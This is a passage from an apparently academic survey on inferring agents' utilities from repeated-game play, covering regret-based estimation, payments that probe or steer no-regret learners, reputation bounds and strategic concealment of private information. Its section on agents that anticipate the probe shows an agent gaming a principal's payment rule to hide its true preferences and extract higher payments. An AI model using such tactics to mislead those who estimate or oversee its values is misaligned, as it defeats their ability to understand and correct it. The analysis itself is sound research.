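In simulations with 10,000 observed rounds and a true λ of 0.5, the joint method had an error of 0.12 in the weights. A method that assumed λ had an error of 0.14 when the assumed value was correct, 0.50 when it was twice the true value and 1.04 when it was half. The two larger errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Doubling the assumed λ halves the estimated weights, which produces an error of 0.5 when the true weight vector has length 1. The joint method avoided errors of scale because Virk and colleagues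 gave it the correct length. When they supplied a wrong length, the estimate of λ was wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights remained accurate.

Normalising is harmless when the observer only wants to know how the player trades off one outcome against another, since a utility function has no natural unit. But the estimated λ then has meaning only relative to the chosen unit, so comparing the precision of two players requires assuming that some outcome matters equally to both.

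### Observations that are nearly in equilibrium

The observer may also measure the actions with error, or the players may carry out their plans imprecisely. A small error can have a large effect on methods that use first-order conditions, such as the condition that a firm's profit doesn't rise when it changes its output slightly. If the recorded output is a little off the peak of the profit curve, the slope there isn't zero. An estimator that minimises these slopes may produce almost flat profit curves, which predict behaviour badly.

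In September 2026, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, proposed measuring how much the players could have gained instead. For each observation, their loss adds up the most that each player could have gained by changing only its own action:

Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, others' observed actions) − Uᵢ(observed actions)].

The estimate is the set of payoff parameters with the smallest average loss. If the payoffs are linear in the parameters, the loss is convex, so an algorithm can find the minimum without getting stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. Each step of the algorithm requires computing each player's best response, but not the equilibrium of the whole game. Constant payoffs would make the loss zero, so the observer again has to fix the scale, for example by requiring the parameters to be non-negative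 and add up to 1.

Ideally, the observer would minimise the squared distance between the observed actions and the nearest equilibrium that the payoffs predict, but that is usually too hard to compute. Feik and his co-authors proved that

(μ − L/2) × squared distance ≤ suboptimality loss ≤ first-order loss,

where μ measures how strongly the players' incentives together push them back towards equilibrium, and L limits how sharply each player's payoff curves. If μ is above L/2, reducing the suboptimality loss to zero also reduces the prediction error to zero.

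They tested the method on 50 simulated Cournot games with 20 firms and 7 markets. Without noise, it predicted new equilibria as well as the first-order method. Once the noise reached about 5% of the observed outputs, the first-order method's errors rose sharply, while the new method's rose gradually. With high noise, more observations made the first-order method worse and the new one better.

The advantage depends on payoffs being nonlinear in a player's own action. Feik and colleagues show that the two losses are identical when payoffs are linear. That includes mixed strategies in any game with a payoff table, such as the running example, because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities. In these games, the observer also has to compute the loss from how often players choose each action rather than from single rounds. A player who randomises correctly will often see after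 a round that another action would have paid more, and a loss computed from that round would count this as a mistake.

### When threats sustain cooperation

None of these methods allows for a player who cooperates now because defecting would provoke punishment later. Regret and quantal regret hold the others' observed actions fixed. The quantal response, sampling and impulse models and the suboptimality loss compare actions within a single round. Liao et al. and Virk et al. extend their methods to Markov games, in which actions change a public state and players value future payoffs, but players still respond only to the current state and not to who did what earlier. These games are also zero-sum, so there is no mutual gain that threats of punishment could sustain.

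Suppose two petrol stations share 100 customers a day equally at a price of $2.00, and prices move in steps of 10 cents. A station that cut its price to $1.90 while the other stayed at $2.00 would serve all 100. If each customer costs the station c to serve, keeping the high price causes no regret when

50(2.00 − c) ≥ 100(1.90 − c), or equivalently c ≥ 1.80.

An analyst who used regret to interpret constant high prices would conclude that a station earns at most 20 cents per customer, even if the true cost were $1.00 and the margin a full dollar. If undercutting would start a permanent price war with no profit for either station, keeping the high price is worthwhile whenever δ is at least 4/9. A competition authority that relied on the regret estimate would mistake collusion for competition between firms with high costs.

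The fit doesn't reveal the error, because regret is zero at any cost between $1.80 and $2.00. Quantal response can make the error larger. If both players in the running example cooperate in 95% of rounds, with independent mistakes, inverting the model at λ = 1 gives α ≈ 5.2, although patient players with α = 1 could behave the same way.

The laboratory comparisons got their good results in settings where threats probably mattered little, so they don't test for this problem. Selten and Chmura rematched their players at random in every round, so a player had little chance to punish a particular opponent. The groups of five in the auction experiment stayed together, but the auctioneer's revenue matched or exceeded what theory predicted, which suggests that the bidders weren't cooperating to keep bids low.

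Lomys and Magnolfi recommend their method mainly for markets with many sellers, and mention that departures from no regret may help to detect collusion. Detecting collusion this way in the petrol example would require outside evidence about costs. If the authority knew that the cost was $1.00, it could calculate that each station gave up $40 a day by not undercutting. That would be hard to explain unless each station expected its rival to react.

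Without such evidence, the observer can look for rounds in which a player defected and check whether the others changed their behaviour afterwards. If a rival's price regularly falls the day after a station cuts its own, the regret calculation uses the wrong comparison. If a threat always deters defection, the record contains no such rounds, and the observer would have to intervene, for instance by paying one station to cut its price for a day and watching how the other responds. Payments can also make the values of no-regret learners easier to infer.

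## Probing the agent with payments and chosen opponents

An observer who can intervene can create comparisons that the record lacks. In the petrol example, fear of a price war keeps both stations at $2.00, and a regret calculation wrongly puts the cost of serving a customer at $1.80 or more. Suppose a competition authority pays the rival to stay at $2.00 whatever happens, and the station believes it will. Undercutting to $1.90 would now gain the station $40 a day, so it keeps the high price only if the authority pays it at least that much. The authority can infer the true cost of $1.00 from this minimum payment.

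Payments also provide a unit of measurement. An observer can use the agent's response to a payment of known size to separate the scale of its payoffs from the precision λ in the quantal response model. Payments can also reveal payoffs that no choice of opponent could. In Morris and Ui's three-strategy game, strategies 1 and 3 can never tie for best, so the player's choices don't reveal the value of y. An observer can make them tie for best by paying the player enough for using either one.

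### Why the switching payment misleads

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* explains why raising the payment for one action until a no-regret learner switches to it fails to measure how much the learner preferred the other action. The learner's choices depend on past payments as well as current ones.

Suppose a player in the running example, with α = 1, faces a program that always cooperates. Cooperating is worth 1 to the player and defecting is worth 2. A principal, who can pay the player, knows the 2 but not α, and wants to find the gap 2 − α. The principal starts by adding a payment of 1 to each action. After every round, it lowers the payment for the action the player just took by 0.1 and raises the other by 0.1, keeping both between 0 and 2. The player defects in the first round and then takes whichever action would have earned more in total so far, including payments. If the totals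 are equal, it takes the action that was worth more in the last round.

| Round | Payment for cooperating | Payment for defecting | Total lead of defecting before the round | Player's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | Defects |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | Defects |
| 11 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1 | Defects |
| 12 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0 | Cooperates |
| 17 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −3 | Cooperates |
| 22 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 | Cooperates |

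The player defects in the first 11 rounds and cooperates in the next 11. It switches in round 12, when the payment for cooperating is 2 higher than for defecting, so an observer who relied on that switch would put the gap at 2 and α at 0. The player goes back to defecting in round 23, when the payments are nearly equal, which would suggest that α is about 2. The player also defects in round 6 and cooperates in round 17, although both rounds offer the same payments.

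Negative regret can make the problem worse. A learner that has earned 50 more than any fixed action would have earned can give up 1 per round for the next 50 rounds and still have no regret. Its choices in those rounds need not reveal anything about its payoffs. A principal who raises and lowers payments to find the switching point may give the learner such a lead.

### Payments that follow the agent

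The principal in the example can still find α by averaging the payments it offered. Over the 22 rounds, the payments average 1.5 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, and the difference equals the gap of 1.

This works because the payment rule makes the principal and the player opponents in a zero-sum game. The player wants to maximise its payoff plus payment, and the principal wants to minimise the same sum. If the two payments must add up to 2, the principal does best with 1.5 and 0.5, because both actions are then worth 2.5 and any other split makes one of them worth more than that.

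The argument covers every no-regret learner:

1. The principal's rule is itself a no-regret algorithm, so the player earns on average little more than it would have under fixed payments of 1.5 and 0.5, which is 2.5 per round.
2. The player has little regret, so always cooperating would have earned little more than 2.5 per round. The average payment for cooperating is therefore at most about 1.5.
3. Always defecting would not have earned much more than 2.5 either, so the average payment for defecting is at most about 0.5.
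4. The two averages add up to 2, so neither can be far below its limit.

In the example, the player earned 55 in 22 rounds, the same as either fixed action would have earned, so its regret was zero. The estimate had no error. The principal could apply the rule without knowing α, because each adjustment depends only on the player's last action. The rule also keeps the player from getting far ahead of the better fixed action, since that action always earns at least 2.5 per round and the player can't average much more.

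With m actions, the payments add up to m, and the average payment for each action approaches 1 − u, where u is the action's utility minus the average utility across actions. So the principal learns the utilities up to an additive constant. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's total regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the principal can learn them to within ε in a number of rounds proportional to (m³ + C²m²)/ε².

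### Several agents

When there are several agents, the principal studies them one at a time. It pays the others to play a particular combination of actions, adjusts the payments to the agent under study as before, and moves on to the next combination. A payment of 2 for the requested action is enough to make obeying worth at least 1 more than disobeying. For two petrol stations with ten possible prices each, the procedure has 20 phases, one for each pairing of a station with a price set by its rival.

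Before each round, the principal sends every agent a private signal that either names the action the principal will reward or tells the agent that it is the one under study. The method assumes that each agent has low regret separately over the rounds with each signal. Otherwise, an agent could build up negative regret while the principal was studying others, then behave arbitrarily when its own turn came.

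The number of rounds is polynomial in M, the number of action profiles, divided by ε². M itself grows quickly, since six stations with ten prices each have a million profiles. Two lower bounds show that no method could avoid either dependence:

- If n agents choose definite actions, a round reveals at most log M bits, while the principal has to learn roughly nM numbers. It therefore needs at least on the order of nM·log(1/ε)/log M rounds.
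- An agent may be acting on utilities that differ from its true ones by up to ε, without enough regret to show it. Ruling this out takes at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, or 2,500 when C = 1 and ε = 0.01.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) reduced the number of rounds to the order of Mn³/ε². It also extended the approach to games with several moves, where the principal sees only the path of play. The agents must keep a separate learning process for each context the principal announces and resume it unchanged when that context returns. Simulated agents can easily do this, but a firm or a person would probably carry lessons from one context to another.

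No matter how many rounds it uses, the principal can't learn the term c(b), which depends only on what the others do. In the running example, this means it can't tell whether the player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The information is also expensive. In the 22-round example, the principal paid a total of 22, which is as much per round as the gap it was measuring. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* shows that the total payment sometimes has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In that paper's example, one agent normally takes an action that leaves everyone else with nothing to gain or lose, so the principal has to pay that agent to do something else in every round it spends studying the others.

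### Steering agents towards an outcome

A principal may want to learn agents' utilities in order to change their behaviour. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) studied how a principal who already knows the utilities can use payments to do this. The principal offers each agent a small bonus for playing its part in the chosen equilibrium and compensation if the others deviate, so that complying is best whatever the others do. Once everyone complies, the compensation is rarely due. In a game with simultaneous moves played for T rounds, the average payment and the distance from a pure equilibrium both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so 10,000 times as many rounds make them ten times smaller. The total payment still has to grow, because any fixed budget fails if the game is long enough. To reach an equilibrium in which agents randomise,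 the principal may also have to recommend actions.

Steering players to an outcome that is not an equilibrium costs more. In the running example, a no-regret learner gains 1 by defecting in any round, so the principal would have to pay each player at least 1 per round for as long as it wanted both to cooperate. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on such constant payments for two-player games.

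A principal who doesn't know the utilities can first learn them to within ε and then steer, adding at least 2ε to its payments to cover the error. Its average result, after payments, approaches the best that any principal could guarantee against no-regret learners.

### Acting without paying

An observer who can take part in the game but can't pay is in a much weaker position. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove this with a game in which an optimiser chooses Top or Bottom and a no-regret learner chooses Left or Right. The optimiser earns nothing from Top. From Bottom it earns 1 if the learner goes Left and, say, 0.1 if the learner goes Right. The optimiser doesn't know which of two sets of payoffs the learner has:

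| | Left, first version | Right, first version | Left, second version | Right, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser plays Top** | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Optimiser plays Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first version, the learner always prefers Right, and the optimiser's best option is to play Bottom and earn 0.1 per round. In the second, the optimiser could play Top slightly more than half the time, which would make Left the learner's best response and earn the optimiser almost 0.5 per round. But while the optimiser keeps playing Bottom, a learner that always plays Right has no regret in either version. A short trial of Top doesn't reveal which version is true, because a learner can ignore it and still have no regret. A long trial loses the optimiser 0.1 per round if the first version is the true one. Whatever method the optimiser uses, some no-regret learner will leave it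 well short of what it could earn in one of the two versions.

The theorem is about an optimiser that also wants to earn as much as possible. An observer who cared only about the answer could play Top for thousands of rounds, and the learner would eventually have to play mostly Left or mostly Right. Even then, the observer could not determine the scale of the payoffs or the term c(b).

The task is easier if the optimiser knows how the learner updates its choices. If the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the better response to the optimiser's last move, the optimiser can find the switching point by binary search. Learners that respond to the whole history are harder to probe, because after 1,000 rounds of Bottom, the optimiser needs another 1,000 rounds of Top to bring the average to half and half. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game with M actions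 where finding the best strategy to commit to takes exponentially many rounds in M against learners of this kind. It takes only polynomially many against learners that also avoid swap regret, meaning they would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, therefore settle for a strategy that no small change would improve much. Under some conditions on the payoffs, their method finds one by shifting the average a little at a time. The number of rounds it needs is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in 1/ε. An observer who uses this method learns how the agent responds to averages close to the ones tried, but little about how it responds to others.

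### Asking for the whole strategy

Lee and Stewart's theorem requires knowing how a player would respond to another player's strategy, which paying for actions in single rounds doesn't show. Experimenters can ask subjects for some of this information directly. Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish eliciting strategies from inferring them from actions, and note that elicitation designs differ in how much freedom they give subjects. The most restrictive designs have subjects choose from a list of strategies.

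Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, elicited strategies from laboratory subjects. In one design, a strategy could depend only on the previous round. Five answers, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round, therefore covered every history of an endless game. Subjects could not express a rule such as punishing for exactly two rounds.

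Most of the strategies that subjects chose were always defecting, tit-for-tat or grim. As five-answer plans, tit-for-tat and grim differ only after a round in which the player defected and the opponent cooperated, when tit-for-tat returns to cooperation and grim keeps defecting. A record of play shows this difference only if an opponent defects and then cooperates again, whereas the submitted plan always shows it. Dal Bó and Fréchette also used the plans to check statistical methods that infer strategies from round-by-round choices, and found that these methods work fairly well.

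A submitted plan still depends on what the player expects the partner to do. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* reports an experiment that also elicited subjects' beliefs about their partners. Subjects who used different strategies had different beliefs, and most strategies made sense given those beliefs. Two subjects with identical payoffs may therefore submit different plans, such as "always defect" and "grim".

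Programmed opponents avoid this problem by fixing the belief. Suppose an experimenter tells a selfish player that the opponent is a program which is grim with probability p and otherwise always defects. If a lone cooperator gets s, the player is indifferent between playing grim and always defecting when

pα/(1 − δ) + (1 − p)s = 2p.

Suppose that, with a 0.75 chance of another round, the player switches to cooperating at p = 1/3. Then 2α + s = 1, which fits both α = 1 with s = −1 and α = 1.5 with s = −2. The experimenter can distinguish these pairs by raising the chance of another round to 0.9. The player would then switch at p = 0.111 under the first pair and 0.133 under the second, so the experimenter needs to measure the switching point precisely.

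The experimenter can test the response rule with a third continuation probability. If α = 1, s = −1 and the player weighs the future as assumed, the player should switch at p = 0.25 when the chance of another round is 0.8. If the player's choices don't change with the continuation probability, the player probably isn't looking ahead, and the equation doesn't apply. The experimenter should also allow for habit, since some people keep cooperating even with robots.

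### Varying the task

An observer can change the task instead of the opponent. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who has the same underlying values across many tasks. A driver, for instance, may care about courtesy whether parking or overtaking. Each task adds its own known reward, and the person acts optimally for the sum of that reward and the underlying values. A learning system watches the person and tries to infer the underlying values, which assign each possible state of the world a number between −1 and 1.

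If the system can choose the tasks, a simple search works. It sets up a task in which the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. Suppose staying has an underlying value of 0.3:

- With no added reward, the person stays, so the value is at least 0.
- With an added reward of −0.5, the person leaves, so the value is at most 0.5.
- With an added reward of −0.25, the person stays, so the value is at least 0.25.

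Each demonstration halves the range, so ten narrow it to about 0.002. The system can test every state in the same demonstration, so the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states. The same search for a switching point failed with the no-regret learner, but it works here because the person responds optimally to each new task, regardless of earlier ones.

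If someone else chooses the tasks, the system can't be sure of learning the values, because the same task may come up every time, but it can still limit its mistakes. In Amin and colleagues' method, the system keeps a region of possible values and acts as if the centre were correct. When its behaviour is worse than the person's by more than ε, the person demonstrates what to do, which rules out half of the region. With d unknown values, the method needs at most on the order of d²·log(d/ε) corrections, and in the worst case every method needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε).

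Two sets of values lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. In a single environment, values that differ by much more than a constant can lead to the same behaviour, even if the system can vary the added rewards freely. For example, if all of the person's actions lead to the same states equally often, the person has no reason to prefer any of them, and the system learns nothing about the person's values from the demonstrations.

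### Agents that anticipate the probe

These methods assume that the agent doesn't change its behaviour to influence what the analyst does next. In the payment example, a player that works out the principal's rule can easily violate this assumption. It can defect until the payments reach 1.8 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting, and then alternate, cooperating first. The payments then switch back and forth between this pair and 1.7 and 0.3, so the average difference between the two payments approaches 1.5, and the principal concludes that α is 0.5 instead of 1.

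The deceptive player earns 2.8 when it cooperates and 2.3 when it defects, an average of 2.55 per round, which is slightly more than the 2.5 it would have earned by playing honestly. If the principal later pays it to cooperate, the player can get 1.5 per round for something it would have done for 1.

Such a player is not a no-regret learner. Against the same payments, always cooperating would have earned 2.75 per round, so its regret keeps growing. But that comparison holds the payments fixed, and the player knows the payments would have fallen if it had always cooperated. The no-regret assumption therefore excludes agents that understand the procedure well enough to hide their preferences.

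## How much play reveals when the agent knows it is watched

An agent that hides its preferences still has to act, and an observer can often learn to predict its actions without learning what it wants. Good prediction requires only that the observer initially assigned some probability to the agent's true strategy. Inferring the utility function is harder, especially when the agent would be worse off if the observer learned it.

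### A limit on total prediction error

Suppose an observer lists the strategies an agent might be following, gives each a prior probability, and updates these by Bayes' rule after every round. Before each round, the observer's forecast q gives every action a probability, while the agent's strategy gives the true probabilities p. Relative entropy measures the error in the forecast:

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x)),

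where the sum runs over the actions x. The error is 0 when the forecast is exactly right, and its unit is the nat. If the agent is certain to cooperate and the forecast gave cooperation a probability of 0.9, the error is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

If the observer's prior puts probability μ on the agent's true strategy, the expected errors, summed over all rounds, cannot exceed −ln μ. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, introduced entropy methods to this subject, and Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, give the argument in three steps:

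1. Let P(h) be the true probability of a record h, and Q(h) the probability the observer gave it beforehand. Because the true strategy has a share μ of the prior, Q(h) is at least μP(h).
2. So ln(P(h)/Q(h)) is at most −ln μ for every record, and its average, d(P‖Q), is too.
3. The chain rule for relative entropy splits d(P‖Q) into the expected errors of the separate rounds, so their sum is at most −ln μ for a record of any length.

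With a prior of μ = 0.001, the total is 6.9 nats, so at most 69 rounds can have an expected error above 0.1, whatever the opponents do. Lowering the prior to one in a million only doubles the total, to 13.8 nats.

Suppose the agent always cooperates, but the observer gives this only a 0.1% probability and is 99.9% sure that the agent tosses a fair coin in every round. The observer's prediction error starts at 0.69 nats and stays above 0.1 for 13 rounds. The errors over the first 15 rounds total 6.88 nats, and those in all later rounds add almost nothing.

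Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update by Bayes' rule learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies (a "grain of truth"). Their formal condition, absolute continuity, is slightly weaker. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that absolute continuity is harmless in a finitely repeated game, where it only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. In an infinite game it is a much stronger condition, because it also covers events that nobody could observe in finite time.

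### Accurate forecasts, unknown utilities

An observer can predict an agent's actions perfectly and still not know its utility function. A player with α = 0.6 and δ = 0.8 and another with α = 1.6 and δ = 0.25 both cooperate forever with an opponent who plays grim trigger. An observer who starts with even odds on the two will soon predict cooperation with near certainty. The odds will still be even after a million rounds, because Bayes' rule changes the odds between two utility functions only when they give the observed action different probabilities.

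The bound also applies only to situations that arise during play. If nobody ever defects, the observer may forecast every round correctly and still not know how the agent would respond to a defection.

Knowing the utilities doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Two players with α = 1 and δ = 0.9 may cooperate forever or defect forever, since both patterns are equilibria. An observer who knew α and δ exactly would still have to see some play to find out which equilibrium the players had settled on.

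### Building a reputation

An agent can take advantage of an observer who assumes that predicting its behaviour means understanding it. Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm that serves a new customer in every round. The firm chooses high or low quality. The customer sees only the quality chosen in past rounds and picks a customised or a standard product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Customised product | Standard product |
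|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low quality always earns the firm 1 more in the current round, and a customer prefers the customised product only if she thinks high quality is at least as likely as low. Suppose customers give a probability of 0.001 to the firm being committed to high quality, meaning it can't choose anything else. An ordinary firm can imitate a committed one by always choosing high quality. A customer who then buys the standard product must have given high quality a probability of at most 1/2, so her prediction error, the negative natural log of that probability, is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. These errors can't add up to more than -ln 0.001, or about 6.9, so at most nine customers will buy the standard product.

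A patient firm can afford nine bad rounds. In every Nash equilibrium, an ordinary firm earns an average of at least

2·(1 − (1 − δ)(−ln μ)/ln 2).

At μ = 0.001, this guarantee is 1.80 for δ = 0.99 and 1.98 for δ = 0.999. It is useful only when δ is above about 0.95, because the firm can always get 1 by providing low quality.

The customers can now predict the firm's behaviour very well, but they still know little about its preferences. If they expect an ordinary firm to imitate a committed one, a long record of high quality doesn't change how likely they think it is that the firm is committed. An observer who concluded from the record that the firm values quality for its own sake would mispredict what it does once it stops caring about future customers.

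When customers see only a noisy signal of quality, the firm needs more time. Suppose the signal is good with probability 2/3 after high quality and 1/3 after low quality. A customer who thinks high and low quality are equally likely makes an error of only 0.057 when quality is in fact high. The limit on the number of customers who buy the standard product rises from nine to about 122 on average.

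Noise also makes a false reputation hard to keep. Mailath and Samuelson review their work with Martin Cripps, which shows that under fairly general conditions on the signals, customers eventually learn that an ordinary firm is not committed to high quality. Once customers are almost convinced that the firm is committed, one bad signal barely changes their minds, so the firm is tempted to cut quality now and then. Over time, customers learn this from the signals.

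These results assume that customers understand how quality produces signals. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, supposes that they slightly overestimate how often a committed firm's signals would be good, putting the probability at 2/3 + ε when high quality really gives 2/3. A firm that always provides high quality then looks a little more like an ordinary firm than a committed one. However small ε is, a sufficiently patient firm can earn no more than it could without a reputation, which in this example is 1 instead of nearly 2.

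When ε is small, the result holds only if the agent is extremely patient. If ε is 0.01, each round of high quality shifts the evidence against commitment by only about 0.0002 nats on average, so moving the odds by a factor of 1,000 takes about 30,000 rounds. But an outside observer whose model of measurement error is slightly wrong faces the same problem, and a longer record makes it worse.

### When rational players cannot predict each other

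The error bound is uninformative when μ is zero. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that this can happen with perfectly rational players in a simple game. Two players each turn a penny to heads or tails. One wins a prize if the pennies match, and the other wins if they don't. The prizes are snacks and drinks that vary by outcome, and neither player knows how much the other likes them.

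Suppose first that the players care only about the current round. A player who predicts the other well and isn't indifferent will choose one side with certainty. If both do this, each expects the other's choice, and the one about to lose would switch. So at least one of them has to randomise, which a rational player does only when the two sides have exactly the same expected payoff.

A player is almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails. Each player's tastes, drawn at random from a continuous range, fix a single probability of heads at which the player would be indifferent. The player's forecast depends only on past play and initial beliefs. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, so a player has at most about a million possible forecasts, and the chance that any of them exactly equals that probability is zero. Therefore, at least one player is predicting badly in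 every round.

Foster and Young extend the result to players who look ahead, with any discount factors below 1 and any way of learning from observed actions. They start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium has both players randomise over all their actions, and add a small private random amount to each payoff. For almost all such payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

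The grain-of-truth assumption in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is the one that fails. Suppose each player believes the other is tossing a biased coin, and tries to learn its bias. A player with this belief almost always strictly prefers one side, so neither player is actually tossing a coin. Their true strategies are complicated patterns of definite choices, and neither prior gives them any weight. John Nachbar argued that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs whose best responses belong to the same family.

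An observer might instead put a prior on the players' tastes and work out the strategy that follows from each. If tastes vary continuously, every exact strategy may have probability zero. Over the first T rounds, the observer's total error is still at most minus the logarithm of the combined prior probability of all the tastes that would have produced the same play so far. But this set of tastes can keep shrinking as T grows, so the total error can keep growing.

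The theorem is about players who act on their predictions. Foster and Young note that average behaviour may still look regular, as when two players use fictitious play and their long-run frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium. An observer who only wants those frequencies can still measure them, but one who uses forecasts against the agent is in the position of the opponent in matching pennies, so the theorem applies.

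### How much an informed player should reveal

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler asked how a player should use private information when the opponent can learn it by watching. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) presents their model and several of their examples. The games are zero-sum. At the start, chance picks one of two states, a or b, and only the informed player learns which. An observer can treat the states as two utility functions that player might have.

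In one example, the informed player chooses Top or Bottom and the opponent chooses Left or Right. The informed player gets 1 for Top and Left in state a, 1 for Bottom and Right in state b, and 0 otherwise. Both players see the actions but not the payoffs.

If the states are equally likely, the informed player can play Top in state a and Bottom in state b, which earns 1/2 on average in the first round whatever the opponent does. But this reveals the state, so from then on the opponent plays Right in state a and Left in state b, and the informed player gets nothing.

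The player can instead act as if it didn't know the state, choosing Top with probability 1 − p in every round, where p is the probability of state a. Against Left it wins only when the state is a and it plays Top, which has probability p(1 − p). Against Right it wins only when the state is b and it plays Bottom, which has the same probability. At p = 1/2 it earns an average of 1/4 per round for ever.

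Revealing part of the information doesn't help. If the player's actions moved the opponent's belief in state a to 1/4 or 3/4, the player could secure only 3/16 per round afterwards. The function p(1 − p) is concave, so any spread in the opponent's beliefs lowers its average. The player therefore does best in the long run by ignoring the information completely. The record of play then has the same probabilities in both states, so an observer who starts with even odds on the state will always have even odds. The observer can still give the correct probability for each action, which is one half.

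The player's patience and the length of the game determine whether hiding is worthwhile. With discounting, revealing at once is worth (1 − δ)/2 on average, so it beats complete concealment when δ is below 1/2. In a game known to last ten rounds, the player can hide for nine, during which an observer learns nothing, and use its information in the last. This yields a total of 9/4 + 1/2 = 2.75, compared with 0.5 from revealing at the start.

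How much the informed player reveals depends on the payoffs. Renault describes a game in which this player can lose only by playing Bottom in state a or Top in state b. The player can always avoid the loss by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b, even though this reveals the state.

In a third game, the opponent has three actions and the best policy is to reveal a little. The entries are the informed player's payoffs.

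| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State a, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **State a, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **State b, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **State b, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An opponent who knows the state can hold the player to 0 by choosing Middle in state a or Left in state b. An opponent who thinks the states equally likely can do the same by choosing Right. The informed player should pick a row at random before the first round and keep to it, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. After the opponent sees Top, state a has probability 3/4, and Top yields an average of 3 against Left and 1 against Middle or Right, so the player averages at least 1 per round.

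| Game | Reveal nothing | Reveal everything | Best policy | What the record shows in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the loss | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | The state |
| Win by matching | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | Nothing |
| Three actions | 0 | 0 | 1 | The state, with 3-to-1 odds |

In the game with three actions, the first round gives the observer about 0.13 nats of information about the state, out of the 0.69 needed to identify it. Later rounds add none, because the player repeats the same row regardless of the state.

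Aumann and Maschler's general theorem covers all three cases. It starts from a curve showing what the informed player could secure per round by revealing nothing, for each belief the opponent might hold. The most the player can secure in the long run is given by the smallest concave curve on or above this one. This is the limit because the opponent's beliefs can't keep moving. With two states and even starting odds, the average change per round in the opponent's probability for state a is at most 1/(2√T) over T rounds, or 0.005 when T is 10,000. Eventually the player must act almost the same way in both states.

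In these games the opponent's own payoffs depend on the hidden state, and the opponent gains whatever the player loses. Under other conditions, concealment can be pointless. According to *Bayesian repeated games and reputation*, every equilibrium has the same payoffs as one in which all the players reveal their own payoffs, if every player knows their own payoffs, nobody discounts the future, and the others can punish a player equally well whatever that player's payoffs are. The running example has a punishment of this kind, since permanent defection holds a player to 0 for every α. The result does not carry over to games with discounting.

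### Learning from an agent that knows more

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) asks whether an uninformed player can catch up with an informed one by playing long enough. A game is drawn at random from a known list. One player knows which game it is, while the other gets a signal that may be wrong. Each player chooses a learning algorithm to play for them, and the algorithms form an equilibrium if neither player could gain in the long run by switching. The benchmark is a player's Stackelberg value, the most the player could earn by committing to a strategy first and having the other best respond.

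For every list of games, there is an equilibrium in which the informed player gets at least the Stackelberg value. The informed player commits to the best strategy for the true game, and the other player uses an algorithm that learns to respond to it. But if the signal is sometimes uninformative, no matter how accurate it is, there are games in which no equilibrium gives the uninformed player the Stackelberg value, even over unlimited rounds.

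The proof uses two games in which the uninformed player has identical payoffs, so it can learn which game is being played only from the other player's behaviour. The informed player chooses A or B, and the uninformed player chooses C or D. The uninformed player's best commitment leads to A and C in game 1 and to B and D in game 2, but the informed player prefers A and C in both. If the algorithms produced these outcomes, an informed player in game 2 would behave as if it were game 1 to get A and C, so the algorithms can't be an equilibrium.

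Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that in some equilibria the uninformed player identifies the game but can't benefit from knowing it. If the player's algorithm exploited this knowledge, the informed player would have a reason to switch to an algorithm that reveals less. The uninformed player could reach the benchmark if increasingly accurate information arrived from outside the game. A competition authority would therefore do better to audit a station's costs than to infer them from prices the station sets knowing that the authority is watching.

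The advantage can also shift from one player to the other when neither knows the game at the start. In one example, the player with the weaker signal can take an action that pays between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other, so this player can identify the game after a single round. The player with the better signal has the same payoffs in both games and learns nothing from them.

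### Misreporting to one's own agent

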